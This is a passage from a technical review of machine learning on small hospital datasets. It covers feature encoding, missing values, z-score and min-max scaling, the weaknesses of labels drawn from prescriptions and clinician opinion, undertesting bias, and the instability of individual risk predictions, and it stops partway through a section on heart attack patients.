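With plenty of records, yes/no columns are close to the best encoding for both methods, as the proof suggests. With few records, the neural network does better with integers than with yes/no columns, even though integers impose a false order on the categories. This is probably because one weight learned from all the records can do less harm than many weights each learned from very few. The ranking is rough, because the shortfalls from the best encoding vary between datasets by about as much as their averages. The support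 vector machine does badly with integers whether records are many or few.

Most hospital datasets belong with the smaller group. One of the 28 datasets, much like the Cleveland data, has 303 records and no feature with more than four categories. At 76 records per category, it falls below the threshold. Even that average can mislead, because some categories may have far fewer records. Chuang and colleagues' aortic stenosis variable averages about 82 patients per category, counting those with no recorded grade, but one category has a single patient.

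The target code in the last row of the table replaces each category with the average outcome of its patients, so if 40% of diabetic patients have the disease, diabetes becomes 0.4. The smoothed version moves the averages of small categories towards the overall average, and on the smaller datasets it was the best of the 14 codes for both methods. Without smoothing, the averages can be badly wrong. In an artificial example with 40 records spread over four categories, Zhu and colleagues found averages of 0.29, 0.27, 0.56 and 0.31, where the true values were 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The developer must also compute the averages from the training patients only. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), including the test patients raised the AUC by an average of 0.021 across 1,208 datasets, an improvement that would disappear with new patients.

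The dialysis study by Chuang and colleagues seems to contradict this. Their target code, computed from training patients only, had an average AUC of 0.67, against 0.78 for yes/no columns. But apart from logistic regression, they used models built from decision trees, and Zhu and colleagues also found that target codes did poorly with tree models when records were few. The dialysis result is uncertain in any case, because the three codes did not differ significantly with the better of Chuang and colleagues' two methods for balancing the outcome groups.

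Chuang and colleagues' third code, which replaces each category with its share of patients, also scored 0.67, but it can give similar numbers to categories with different risks. In their data, calcium in the aorta was graded on X-rays from 0 to 3, and the grades covered 31%, 22%, 28% and 19% of the patients with a reading. Coding by frequency therefore puts grade 0 closest to grade 2, although 25% of the patients with grade 0 had a cardiovascular event, compared with 54% of those with grade 2.

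No single code is best for every dataset and model. *A benchmark of categorical encoders for binary classification* (Matteucci, Arzamasov and Böhm, 2023) compared 32 versions of codes on 50 datasets, using five methods that included support vector machines but not neural networks. Yes/no columns and binary digits were both among the four best overall. However, the ranking of codes depended heavily on the method, and the rankings for decision trees and support vector machines had an average correlation of only 0.3. A developer who picks a code because it did best in another study may therefore find that it does worse with a different model.

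### Ordered answers and clinical cut-offs

Integers make sense for categories that have an order. *Prediction of Clinically Significant Depressive Symptoms at 2-Year Follow-Up in Older Adults* (Khorram, Nilforooshan and colleagues, 2026) used data from a large English study of ageing in which people rated their own health from excellent (1) to poor (5). Across six methods, integers raised the average AUC by 0.013 compared with yes/no columns. The gain came mainly from tree models and from a method that compares patients with their nearest neighbours. The support vector machine had the same AUC with both codes. The samples had more than 3,000 people each, so the extra columns did little harm. Using one column instead of five might help more in a small hospital dataset, but the paper did not test this.

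It isn't always obvious which categories are ordered. *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction* used integers for ordered items and yes/no columns for unordered ones, and treated education as unordered. *Categorical distance correlation under general encodings* gives education as its example of an ordered category. It also allows unequally spaced values, such as 1, 3 and 6, when some neighbouring levels are further apart than others, but someone has to choose those values too.

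Developers sometimes turn a measurement into a category. *Deep Learning for Emergency Department Sustainability* coded each vital sign as normal or abnormal, with body temperatures from 35 °C to 37 °C as normal, on the grounds that rescaling blurs clinical boundaries. That argument is partly mistaken, because the usual rescalings keep the order of the values, so a network can still learn a boundary at 37 °C if the data support one. Coding supplies the boundary in advance, which may help when there are too few patients for the network to find it. But it gives temperatures of 34 °C and 41 °C the same value, and a small difference in a reading, such as 37.1 °C instead of 36.9 °C, changes the input from 0 to 1.

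In *Assessing Revisit Risk in Emergency Department Patients*, two kinds of neural network performed better with coarser codes, which used three age bands instead of six and classed vital signs as normal or abnormal instead of low, normal or high. The comparison also changed how diagnoses were grouped, so the improvement could have come from any of the three changes.

### Missing results and tests nobody ordered

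An empty field for a blood test often means no doctor saw a reason to order the test. The gap can therefore carry information about the patient, and the developer has to choose a number to fill it.

The worst way to record a missing value is with a placeholder such as 999 that the program then treats as a measurement. Missing values can be harder to notice in yes/no columns. If a column for anaemia holds 1 for patients who have it and 0 for everyone else, as in the Sahara scheme, a 0 may mean a normal blood count or no blood count. Two columns, one for "tested" and one for "abnormal", can separate these cases. A patient without a test is then (0, 0), a normal result (1, 0) and an abnormal one (1, 1). This puts the untested patient closer to the normal one than to the abnormal one, which is often sensible but is still an assumption. Three yes/no columns, one for each case, would put all three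 at equal distances.

Another option is to treat "missing" as one more category. *Beyond microbial abundance*, a study that predicts disease from the body's microbes, did this for items such as sex, country and antibiotic use. The extra category may have a specific meaning. In the dialysis data, 101 patients have a dash instead of a grade for aortic stenosis, and the counts for a leaking aortic valve also leave out exactly 101. These are probably patients with no usable heart ultrasound. Of the 101, 45 (45%) had a cardiovascular event, compared with 105 of the 277 (38%) with no stenosis. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a flexible model may learn it anyway, and that pattern would mislead the model at a hospital that scans every patient.

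Developers can also fill the gaps with estimates. Khorram and colleagues used the average for numbers and the most common answer for categories, which makes an untested patient look typical. Chuang and colleagues used models built from random trees to predict missing values from the patient's other values. This uses more of the record, but the method makes random choices, so two runs can fill the same gap with different numbers.

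### Z-scores and min-max scaling

Measurements are already numbers, but their units are arbitrary. The two common remedies are

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

A z-score is a value minus the average $\mu$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the values spread around the average. Min-max scaling maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1.

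Two hypothetical patients both have normal platelet counts, 250 and 210 thousand per microlitre, but they differ in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. The first has a normal level of 1.0 mg/dl, and the second has 4.0, a sign of serious kidney disease. In this example, creatinine in the training patients has a standard deviation of 1.0 and ranges from 0.5 to 10.5, while platelets have a standard deviation of 80 and range from 50 to 450. The radial kernel uses the squared distance between the two patients, which is the sum of the squared differences in the two features.

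| Scale | Creatinine gap | Platelet gap | Squared distance | Share due to creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine in mg/dl, platelets in thousands | 3 | 40 | 1,609 | 0.6% |
| Creatinine in µmol/l, platelets in thousands | 265.2 | 40 | 71,931 | 98% |
| Z-scores | 3 | 0.5 | 9.25 | 97% |
| Min-max | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 90% |

In the first row, the kidney disease hardly affects the distance. A third patient with healthy kidneys and a platelet count of 210 would be at a squared distance of 1,600 from the first patient, almost the same as the 1,609 for the patient with kidney disease. European laboratories often report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and in that unit creatinine dominates the distance instead. With z-scores and $\gamma = 0.1$, the first patient's similarity is 0.98 to the third patient and 0.40 to the patient with kidney disease.

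The two scalings also give different similarities. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the min-max distances are so short that both similarities are about 0.99, so a developer who changes the scaling must tune $\gamma$ again. Scaling also gives each feature roughly equal influence, whether or not it is related to the disease. This is a better default than letting the laboratory's choice of unit determine each feature's influence.

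### Uneven gradients and saturated units

A neural network can represent the same formulas whether or not its inputs are scaled. If platelet counts are 250 times as large as creatinine levels, a weight 1/250 as large cancels the difference, but that weight is hard to find during training.

Because the corrections scale with the input, those to the platelet weight are about 250 times as large as those to the creatinine weight. A step size small enough to keep the platelet weight from overshooting barely moves the creatinine weight. Adam, the default training method in scikit-learn's neural networks, removes much of this imbalance by adjusting the step for each weight separately. But if both weights move by 0.001, the hidden unit's sum still changes by 0.25 through platelets and by 0.001 through creatinine.

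Unscaled inputs can also saturate a unit. Suppose a tanh unit starts with a weight of 0.1 on unscaled platelets. Counts of 150 and 400 give sums of 15 and 40, and tanh turns both into 1 to more than ten decimal places. The unit has the same output for every patient, and because the curve is flat there, the corrections that backpropagation sends through it are practically zero. A random starting weight of −0.1 would make the output −1 for every patient, and either start in effect removes the unit from the network. With z-scores, the same weight gives sums about 0.3 apart and close to zero, where tanh is almost a straight line and training works normally.

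Many current networks use rectified linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. Their output doesn't flatten out for large positive sums, but a unit whose sum is negative for every training patient outputs zero and receives no corrections. Large unscaled inputs also make this more likely.

Scaling also affects the penalty on large weights. A feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect when its unit gives smaller numbers, so a network or linear support vector machine trained on unscaled data penalises some features more than others because of their units.

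### The scale is an estimate too

Z-scores need a standard deviation, and the developer has to estimate it from the training patients. For normally distributed data the typical relative error is about

$$\frac{\text{SE}(s)}{\sigma} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}$$

where $s$ is the estimate and $n$ the number of patients. That is 4.5% for 250 patients and 11% for 40. The squared gaps in a radial kernel are then off by about 9% and 23%. Many blood tests have a long tail of high values, which makes the estimate worse. For an exponential distribution, a simple model of such a tail, the error in the standard deviation is about twice as large.

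An error in a feature's scale stretches or shrinks that feature by the same factor for all patients. A neural network can largely compensate by learning a slightly different weight. A radial support vector machine is less able to compensate because it applies one $\gamma$ to every feature, so it can't scale creatinine up and platelets down at the same time.

Min-max scaling is much more fragile because it depends on only two patients per feature, the lowest and the highest. Suppose the creatinine of 10.5 in the example belonged to one man and the next highest value was 4.5. About 37% of bootstrap samples would leave him out. Without him in the training sample, the range shrinks from 10 to 4, and the gap between the patients with 1.0 and 4.0 becomes two and a half times as large, growing from 0.30 to 0.75. With $\gamma = 1$, their similarity falls from 0.90 to 0.56. Z-scores would change less.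 With 250 patients and an average of 1.2, removing him would lower the standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.81, so the gap would grow by about a quarter, from 3.0 to 3.7.

Robust scaling avoids most of this by subtracting the median and dividing by the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, which one extreme patient hardly affects. *ViTaL* (2025), a dataset for recognising ovarian tumours, uses min-max scaling for age, body mass index and tumour diameter, which stay within known limits. It uses robust scaling for some tumour markers, which can be extremely high in cancer patients. With any method, developers should calculate the scaling values from the training set alone, since using all patients leaks information from the test set.

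### Experiments with and without scaling

Hsu and colleagues illustrated the gain from scaling with one dataset and one method. *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine* (Maggioni and Spinelli, 2023) tested unscaled data, min-max scaling and z-scores on several medical datasets. It tried seven kernels on each and averaged the errors over 96 random splits, with three quarters of the records used for training. *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scalings across 14 methods, including neural networks and linear support vector machines, but used a single split and default settings. The table gives test errors in percent. The "range" column shows min-max scaling for Maggioni and Spinelli. For Pinheiro and colleagues, it shows a similar method that divides each value by the feature's largest absolute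 value.

| Study | Data | Model | Unscaled | Range | Z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maggioni and Spinelli | Parkinson's disease, 195 records | Support vector machine, best kernel | 19.2 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Maggioni and Spinelli | Breast cancer, 569 | Support vector machine, best kernel | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Maggioni and Spinelli | Heart disease, 297 | Support vector machine, best kernel | 23.5 | 18.0 | 17.5 |
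| Pinheiro and colleagues | Breast cancer, 569 | Linear support vector machine | 7.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Pinheiro and colleagues | Breast cancer, 569 | Neural network | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Pinheiro and colleagues | Heart disease, 303 | Linear support vector machine | 49.5 | 40.7 | 38.5 |
| Pinheiro and colleagues | Heart disease, 303 | Neural network | 64.8 | 45.1 | 49.5 |

Scaling helped in every row, and the choice between the two scalings mattered much less. Pinheiro and colleagues' heart disease test set had about 91 patients, so the network's gap between 45.1% and 49.5% is about four patients. Their heart disease errors are much higher than Maggioni and Spinelli's, probably because their models had to predict all five values of the original label instead of a yes-or-no answer. Maggioni and Spinelli's reported errors are slightly too low because they chose the best kernel by its error on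 the test patients.

Scaling also made a model steadier in their experiments. On the unscaled Parkinson's data, a linear kernel with an added constant had an average error of 56%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points across the 96 splits. Min-max scaling reduced the average error to 13.4% and the standard deviation to 5 points.

Scaling can make a radial kernel less accurate if the developer doesn't adjust the other settings. Maggioni and Spinelli set the kernel's width equal to the largest standard deviation among the features. After z-scoring, every standard deviation is 1, so the width was 1. But the breast cancer data have 30 features, so the average squared distance between two patients was about 60, which gives a similarity of around one in ten trillion. Most patients therefore had almost no similarity to any other, and the error was 36.6%, about the same as calling every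 tumour benign. The same kernel had an error of 12.9% with min-max scaling and 8.6% with unscaled data. Tuning the width would probably have avoided most of the added error.

Scaling can also hurt when the features already share a scale. Maggioni and Spinelli tested 358 skin disease records in which nearly all the features are grades from 0 to 3. Their lowest error was 1.6% without scaling, 1.9% with min-max scaling and 3.2% with z-scores. Pinheiro and colleagues saw a similar effect outside medicine, when identifying types of glass. Dividing by the largest value raised the linear support vector machine's error from 32% to 49%, perhaps because smaller inputs need larger weights, which the default penalty discouraged.

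Z-scores can give rare yes/no findings too much influence. If 2 of 250 patients have a finding, its standard deviation is 0.089, so z-scoring widens the gap between "yes" and "no" from 1 to 11.2. The finding then adds 126 to the squared distance between a patient who has it and one who doesn't, while a finding that half the patients have adds 4. If three of the 250 patients had the rare finding instead of two, it would add 84. Min-max scaling keeps the gap at 1. Applying z-scores to the whole table, including yes/no columns, therefore gives the rarest findings the most influence over distances.

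## Past prescriptions and diagnoses as the answers to learn

The label in the Cleveland data comes from an angiogram, an X-ray of the patient's heart arteries. The label in the Sahara data is the list of medicines that one doctor chose. Training works the same way on both, so a good score means that the model agrees with the angiogram on the Cleveland data and with the doctor on the Sahara data.

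### Test results, opinions and prescriptions

A reference test such as an angiogram measures the disease itself, but someone still has to choose a cut-off. The Cleveland team set theirs at a 50% narrowing of the vessel's diameter, so patients with narrowings of 49% and 51% get opposite labels.

Many diagnoses have no definitive test, so the label is a doctor's opinion. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, collect earlier measurements of how well specialists agree, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.34 for pathologists classifying abnormal breast tissue, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and 0.085 for clinicians identifying pneumonia from chest X-ray reports.

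A prescription is an even weaker guide to the right answer, because it records what one doctor did on one day. The choice depends on the patient's illness, the price of the medicine, the hospital's stock and the doctor's training. The Sahara labels do not show whether any patient improved.

A model that learns from prescriptions therefore learns habits. Suppose that doctors give a medicine to a share $q$ of patients with identical features, and the model's output for them is $p$. The average cross-entropy loss is

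$$-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. If a hospital's doctors give a beta blocker to 70% of men and 40% of women with the same findings, a perfectly trained model reproduces that gap. More records would only make the copy more exact.

Differences in doctors' prescribing habits also add instability when several doctors supply the labels. For example, if seven of 12 similar patients were treated by a doctor who always prescribes a beta blocker and five by a colleague who never does, the model's probability would be 7/12, or 0.58, and it would recommend the medicine to the next such patient. If the hospital drew 12 new patients from the same mix, the colleague's patients would be in the majority about 19% of the time, reversing the recommendation. The Sahara prescriptions apparently all came from one doctor, which avoids this problem, but the models could learn only his habits.

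### Many medicines at once

Every training patient is an example of one of two answers for a yes-or-no diagnosis, but the same patients provide far fewer examples of each medicine in a prescription. The five doctor's lists that Alzaharani and Hannan printed contain 23 of the 52 medicines, and 11 of those appear in only one list. Five patients are too few to show how common each medicine was among all 375, but a medicine that 2% of patients take would have only about five recipients in a training set of 250.

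The model could treat each complete list as a single answer, but 52 medicines allow about 4.5 quadrillion lists. The five printed patients all have different lists, so many lists would probably have only one example. Developers more often have the model give a separate probability for each medicine, as the Sahara output layer does. This needs fewer examples but can't enforce rules about which medicines belong together.

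Ramipril and losartan both lower blood pressure through the same hormone system, and doctors rarely combine them because the pair can harm the kidneys. Suppose that among ten similar patients, four take ramipril, four take losartan and two take neither. A model that learns these frequencies gives each medicine a probability of 0.4. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it predicts neither medicine, although eight of the ten patients received one. With a threshold of 0.35, it predicts both, which none of the patients received.

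Medicines meant to be taken together cause the opposite problem. Doctors usually give aspirin and clopidogrel together after placing a stent in an artery. If a model chooses only the more probable medicine, and gives aspirin a probability of 0.52 and clopidogrel 0.48, it prescribes aspirin alone. A slightly different training sample could lead it to prescribe clopidogrel alone.

Predicting doses would make the task harder, and the Sahara output does not include them. Three dose levels for each medicine would increase the number of outputs from 52 to 156 and split the patients who received each medicine among three outputs. A model could instead predict the dose as a number, but minimising the squared error would lead it to predict an average. If half of similar patients take 75 mg of aspirin and half take 300 mg, the prediction would be 187.5 mg, a dose none of them takes.

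### Why predictions drift towards the commonest list

If 20 of 250 training patients (8%) receive a medicine, the best estimate for every patient, with no other information, is a probability of 0.08. The probability exceeds 0.5 only if a patient's findings are more than 11.5 times as common among recipients as among everyone else. Twenty recipients rarely provide enough evidence for such a strong pattern, and a penalty on large weights pulls the estimate back towards 0.08. The model therefore predicts the medicine for almost no one. Similarly, it predicts a medicine that 70% of patients take for nearly everyone, except patients whose findings are at least 2.3 times as common among those who do not take it.

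The result is a list of the medicines that more than half the patients receive, which may be why the backpropagation network gave the same list to four of the five Sahara patients whose lists are printed. A model like this can look stable when retrained, because most medicines are taken by far more or far fewer than half the patients. But if 52% of patients take a medicine, fewer than half would take it in about a quarter of new samples of 250 patients, and it could then disappear from every patient's list at once.

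### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues measured how much a model depends on the doctor who labels its training data. They used 60 hourly records, chosen at random from 80,291 from the intensive care unit of Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow. Each record held six values: heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, the oxygen concentration the patient was breathing, and doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, which support a failing circulation. Eleven consultants independently graded every record from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). The abstract reports a kappa of 0.383 for the Glasgow records, which apparently measures agreement among the consultants, although the wording could also refer to the models.

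The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's grades. The patients, features and method were the same for all 11 models, so only the labels and the forests' random choices differed. They ran the models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, half from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died there.

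Kappa between pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48 and averaged 0.255. Support vector machines gave comparable results. The 11 models together agreed less about the patients who left alive (0.174) than about those who died (0.267). Agreement rose to 0.29 for survivors and 0.58 for deaths when the researchers used single decision trees, combined each patient's grades over the last five hours and allowed a wider range of scores to count as a prediction of survival or death.

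Careful labelling does not remove the problem. Consultants 2 and 8 each graded consistently enough for a model to reproduce their grades well, but they used the scale differently. Of the 60 records, consultant 2 gave six an E and two a C, while consultant 8 gave one an E and 22 a C. In Bern, consultant 2's model put 11.2% of records in grade E and consultant 8's model put 1.5% there, and the kappa between the two models was 0.27. A hospital that happened to ask consultant 8 would have a model that rarely triggers an alarm.

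Some of the disagreement probably comes from the small sample. With 60 records and five grades, a model may learn a grade from only one or two examples. Two models trained on the same consultant's grades for different patients would therefore also disagree. The study didn't compare such models, so its results can't separate the effect of the consultant from that of the small sample.

A common remedy is to train on the majority vote of several doctors. In this study, a model trained on the vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 in Bern, where 1 is perfect, while a model trained on the vote of only those consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well scored 0.438. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that developers should check each doctor's consistency before taking a vote. That may be right, but the score counted grades B, C and D as wrong in all cases, because every patient had either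 left alive or died. It therefore favoured labels with many As and Es, whether or not they were more accurate.

High overall agreement between clinicians can hide disagreement about which findings are present. In a newer study, *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, clinicians labelled findings outside the lungs with an overall agreement of 0.87, but agreement was 0.97 on absent findings and only 0.25 on present ones. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, just as most medicines are absent from most prescriptions, so absent findings dominate the overall figure. When the clinicians repeated the task after three weeks, their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.94, although absent findings inflate that figure too. A model could consistently reproduce one clinician's labels and still conflict with another's on many of the findings that matter.

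### Patients nobody tested

Many datasets define a disease by a positive laboratory test and count patients without a test as healthy. A model then learns partly who gets tested. If the test is accurate, and doctors choose whom to test using only the recorded features, the share of positive labels among patients with features $x$ is

$$P(\text{labelled sick} \mid x) = P(\text{sick} \mid x) \times P(\text{tested} \mid x)$$

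Suppose two patients each have a 30% risk of a disease, but doctors test 90% of people like the first and 40% of people like the second. A model trained on recorded diagnoses learns risks of 27% and 12%, no matter how many records it has.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, simulated the effect of undertesting with support vector machines that used a radial kernel. They created two groups of equal size, one at higher risk than the other, and gave each patient ten features. A patient was sick if a score computed from the features exceeded 5. In a fully tested group, every sick patient had a test. In the most undertested group, patients with a score above 7 always had a test, and the others had a 5% chance of one. They trained on 2,000 patients, measured the AUC against the true condition of 20,000 others, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives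 the median AUC in each group.

| Who went untested | False "healthy" labels | AUC, low-risk group | AUC, high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sick patients | none | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| Sick patients in the low-risk group | 26% of that group | 0.974 | 0.984 |
| Sick patients in the high-risk group | 68% of that group | 0.850 | 0.900 |

Undertesting the low-risk group did little harm to the model, even though nearly all the sick patients in that group were mislabeled. Most sick patients were in the high-risk group, and their correct labels were enough to place the decision boundary. Undertesting the high-risk group removed most of the correct examples of illness. The AUC then fell in both groups, and it fell further in the low-risk group, whose labels were all correct, because the model used one boundary for both.

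The damage was greater when the relationship between the features and the disease also differed between the two groups, as heart attacks may cause different symptoms in women and men. In one such setting, the AUC was 6 points lower in the second group even with full testing, and 21.5 points lower when that group was severely undertested.

Unlike real diseases, these simulated ones followed exactly from the features, and 2,000 patients is more than most small hospital studies have. The AUC also understates the harm because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. Chang and colleagues proved that the ranking can stay correct despite undertesting if sicker patients are always more likely to get a test, but by the formula above the predicted risks would still be too low.

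In records from a Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures, which are used in definitions of sepsis, in 15.2% of admissions of White patients and 13.0% of admissions of Black patients. The difference doesn't prove that Black patients were undertested, since the two groups may have had different illnesses.

A developer can avoid false negative labels by training only on tested patients, as in the Cleveland data, where angiography supplied the labels. But a model trained on people whom doctors chose to test may work badly for everyone else. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a method that also uses untested patients. It trains a model on the tested patients and uses it to give each untested patient a probability of disease instead of a 0. It then retrains on everyone and repeats these two steps until the results settle. A second model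 estimates each patient's chance of being tested, and the method lowers an untested patient's probability more when that chance was high. On simulated data and hospital records of sepsis, this reduced the gap between groups without lowering the AUC. The simulations used 20,000 training patients, so the method's value for a few hundred is unknown.

A 0 for a medicine in the prescription data is as ambiguous as a missing test. The doctor may have rejected the medicine, never considered it, or known that the patient already had it at home.

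### Learning from what happened to the patient

Some datasets record how patients fared after treatment, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know than a past prescription. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict such outcomes in five trials of antipsychotic medicines for schizophrenia in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024). The trials randomly assigned patients to a medicine or a placebo, so doctors' habits did not determine who received which. The label was whether a patient's symptoms were mild enough after four weeks to count as remission. This label still depends partly on opinion, because clinicians rate the symptoms.

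The data covered 1,513 patients and 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. The main model was an elastic net, a form of regression with a penalty on large weights. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.50 for random guessing.

| How they tested the model | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
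|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| By cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Random forests showed the same pattern, with more overfitting. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the trials' patients may have differed too much, that the trials may not have collected the right information, or that outcomes may depend on details of each trial, such as recruitment. They argue that researchers should distrust any model that hasn't been tested on an independent sample.

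Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025, *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*) attribute the original study's poor results to the number of predictors instead. They used 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same data archive, including the original five, and kept 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received an antipsychotic. They mixed patients from all the trials, so differences between trials couldn't explain a poor result. Adding random numbers as extra predictors, up to the original totals, lowered balanced accuracy from 0.58 to 0.54 for the elastic net and from 0.61 to 0.53 for the random forest. These scores are about as low as the original study's results across trials.

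With only the 33 predictors, a combination of five models scored 0.60 when trained on 384 patients and 0.63 when trained on 4,384. Trained on the larger set, it scored 0.68 on three further trials. Hieronymus and colleagues chose the predictors partly because they looked promising in preliminary analyses, which may make these scores slightly too high. They warn that the models may have learned something trivial, such as that patients who start close to the remission cut-off are more likely to cross it. They do not claim to have ruled out differences between trials as part of the cause.

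Other follow-ups have found predictions that hold in other groups of patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* used data from 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Models trained on either group predicted remission in the other with a balanced accuracy of about 0.64 to 0.66, and models using only eight or nine variables did about as well as those using the full set. In depression, Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression* that models using clinical features and brain scans predicted treatment outcomes across two trials with 363 patients in total.

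The dispute about predictors matters for small hospital datasets because they can have few patients per predictor. Chekroud and colleagues pooled four trials and had at least 1,032 training patients for 217 predictors, while the Sahara models had 250 for 160 inputs. The Sahara task was probably easier in one respect, because the doctor chose the medicines from much the same findings that the models received. A patient's recovery also depends on much that no one recorded, so a model can match past prescriptions far better than it could predict whether they helped.

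## How the number of training patients changes an individual's result

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 300 heart attack patients to predict who will die within 30 days. A different 300 patients from the same hospital would produce a different model, even with the same method and settings. If 7% of such patients die, a sample of 300 has 21 deaths on average, but by chance the number would be between about 12 and 30 in 95% of samples.

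The variation is larger for any particular kind of patient. Suppose 30 of the 300 patients have low blood pressure and a true risk of death of 30%. On average, nine of them would die, but the number would commonly range from four to 14, giving an observed risk between 13% and 47%. With 3,000 patients, 300 of them with low blood pressure, the range would be 25% to 35%. A model trained on the smaller sample can therefore give the next patient with low blood pressure a risk that is far too high or too low. Any variation from the random seed adds to this.

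### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, measured sampling variation in a simulation where they knew every person's true risk, $p$. They set it by

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = X$$

where the left side is the log-odds of the outcome and $X$ is a single predictor that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Half the simulated population has the outcome. Each person also had ten random numbers unrelated to the outcome, much like the irrelevant items in a hospital record. The two researchers drew 1,000 samples of the same size and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to each. A lasso penalty pulls the weights towards zero and drops some predictors altogether. They then used all 1,000 models to predict the risks of the same 100,000 new people.

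They compared the models at four levels, from the whole population down to one person. The table shows what happened with 100 training patients.

| Level | What should be similar from model to model | Result with 100 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk in the population | Between 0.42 and 0.58 for 95% of models (true value 0.50) |
| Distribution | The spread of predicted risks from low to high | Clearly different shapes, and calibration that varied widely |
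| Subgroup | The average predicted risk in one group, here people with $X$ below −1 | Mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 (true value about 0.12) |
| Individual | One person's predicted risk | From 0.14 to 0.85 for a person with a true risk of about 0.5 |

The last row gives the lowest and highest of 1,000 estimates and the first row gives the middle 95%, so the two ranges are not directly comparable. Even so, the individual estimates were far less stable than the average risk. Riley and Collins followed nine people with true risks from 0.1 to 0.9. With 50 or 100 training patients, the estimates for most of them ranged from 0 to 1. With 5,000, the average risk stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, but the estimate for a person with a true risk of 0.5 could still be off by about 0.1.

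An individual's estimate varies more than the average estimate because errors in the weights tend to cancel out across a population but not within one person. Suppose a model has, by chance, a weight of 0.3 on one of the random numbers. This raises the predicted risk of people with high values and lowers it for people with low values, so the average hardly changes. But a person with a value of 2 has 0.6 added to their log-odds, which raises a risk of 0.50 to 0.65 but a risk of 0.05 to only 0.09. Instability is therefore usually easiest to see in patients with risks near the middle of the range.

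A dataset can therefore be large enough to estimate a population's overall risk but too small to give stable estimates for individual patients. In this simulation, a developer would need 385 patients to estimate the overall risk to within 0.05. At that size, calibration and average error began to stabilize, but individual estimates still varied widely.

### Measuring instability with one dataset

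Outside simulations, nobody knows the true risks, and a hospital has only one sample. Riley and Collins recommend a bootstrap procedure that uses the training data again:

1. Use the finished model to predict a risk, $\hat p_i$, for each of the $N$ patients in the training data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of $N$ patients from the same data, with replacement.
3. Repeat the whole development process on this sample, including any tuning and any selection of predictors, to get a bootstrap model.
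4. Use the bootstrap model to predict a risk, $\hat p_{bi}$, for every original patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $B$ bootstrap models, with $B$ at least 200.
6. Summarise how far each patient's predictions differ, in plots and in numbers.

The main number is the mean absolute prediction error, the average gap between a patient's original prediction and the bootstrap predictions:

$$\text{MAPE}_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\hat p_{bi} - \hat p_i\right| \qquad\qquad \text{average MAPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{MAPE}_i$$

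For example, if a patient's original predicted risk is 0.30 and five bootstrap models give 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60, the gaps are 0.20, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, and the patient's error is their mean, 0.15. The average over all patients can hide individual errors like this one, so Riley and Collins advise plotting every patient's error against the original prediction.

Despite its name, the measure compares a model with refitted versions of itself, not with the truth, so a stable but wrong model scores well. The procedure can also make very flexible models look more stable than they are. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients, so the model that predicts a patient's risk has often been trained on that patient's own outcome. A model that memorises outcomes may give these patients nearly the same prediction each time but still be unstable for new ones.

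### Heart attack patients

Riley and Collins applied the procedure to data from GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attack. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. The seven predictors were sex, age, high blood pressure, low blood pressure, a fast heart rate, a previous heart attack, and the number of electrocardiogram leads with ST elevation. They also drew smaller random subsets to see the effect of sample size. The 500-patient row below comes from Riley and colleagues, who used the same data and added systolic blood pressure as an eighth predictor.

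The table includes events per parameter, which is the number of patients with the outcome divided by the number of weights the program could estimate.

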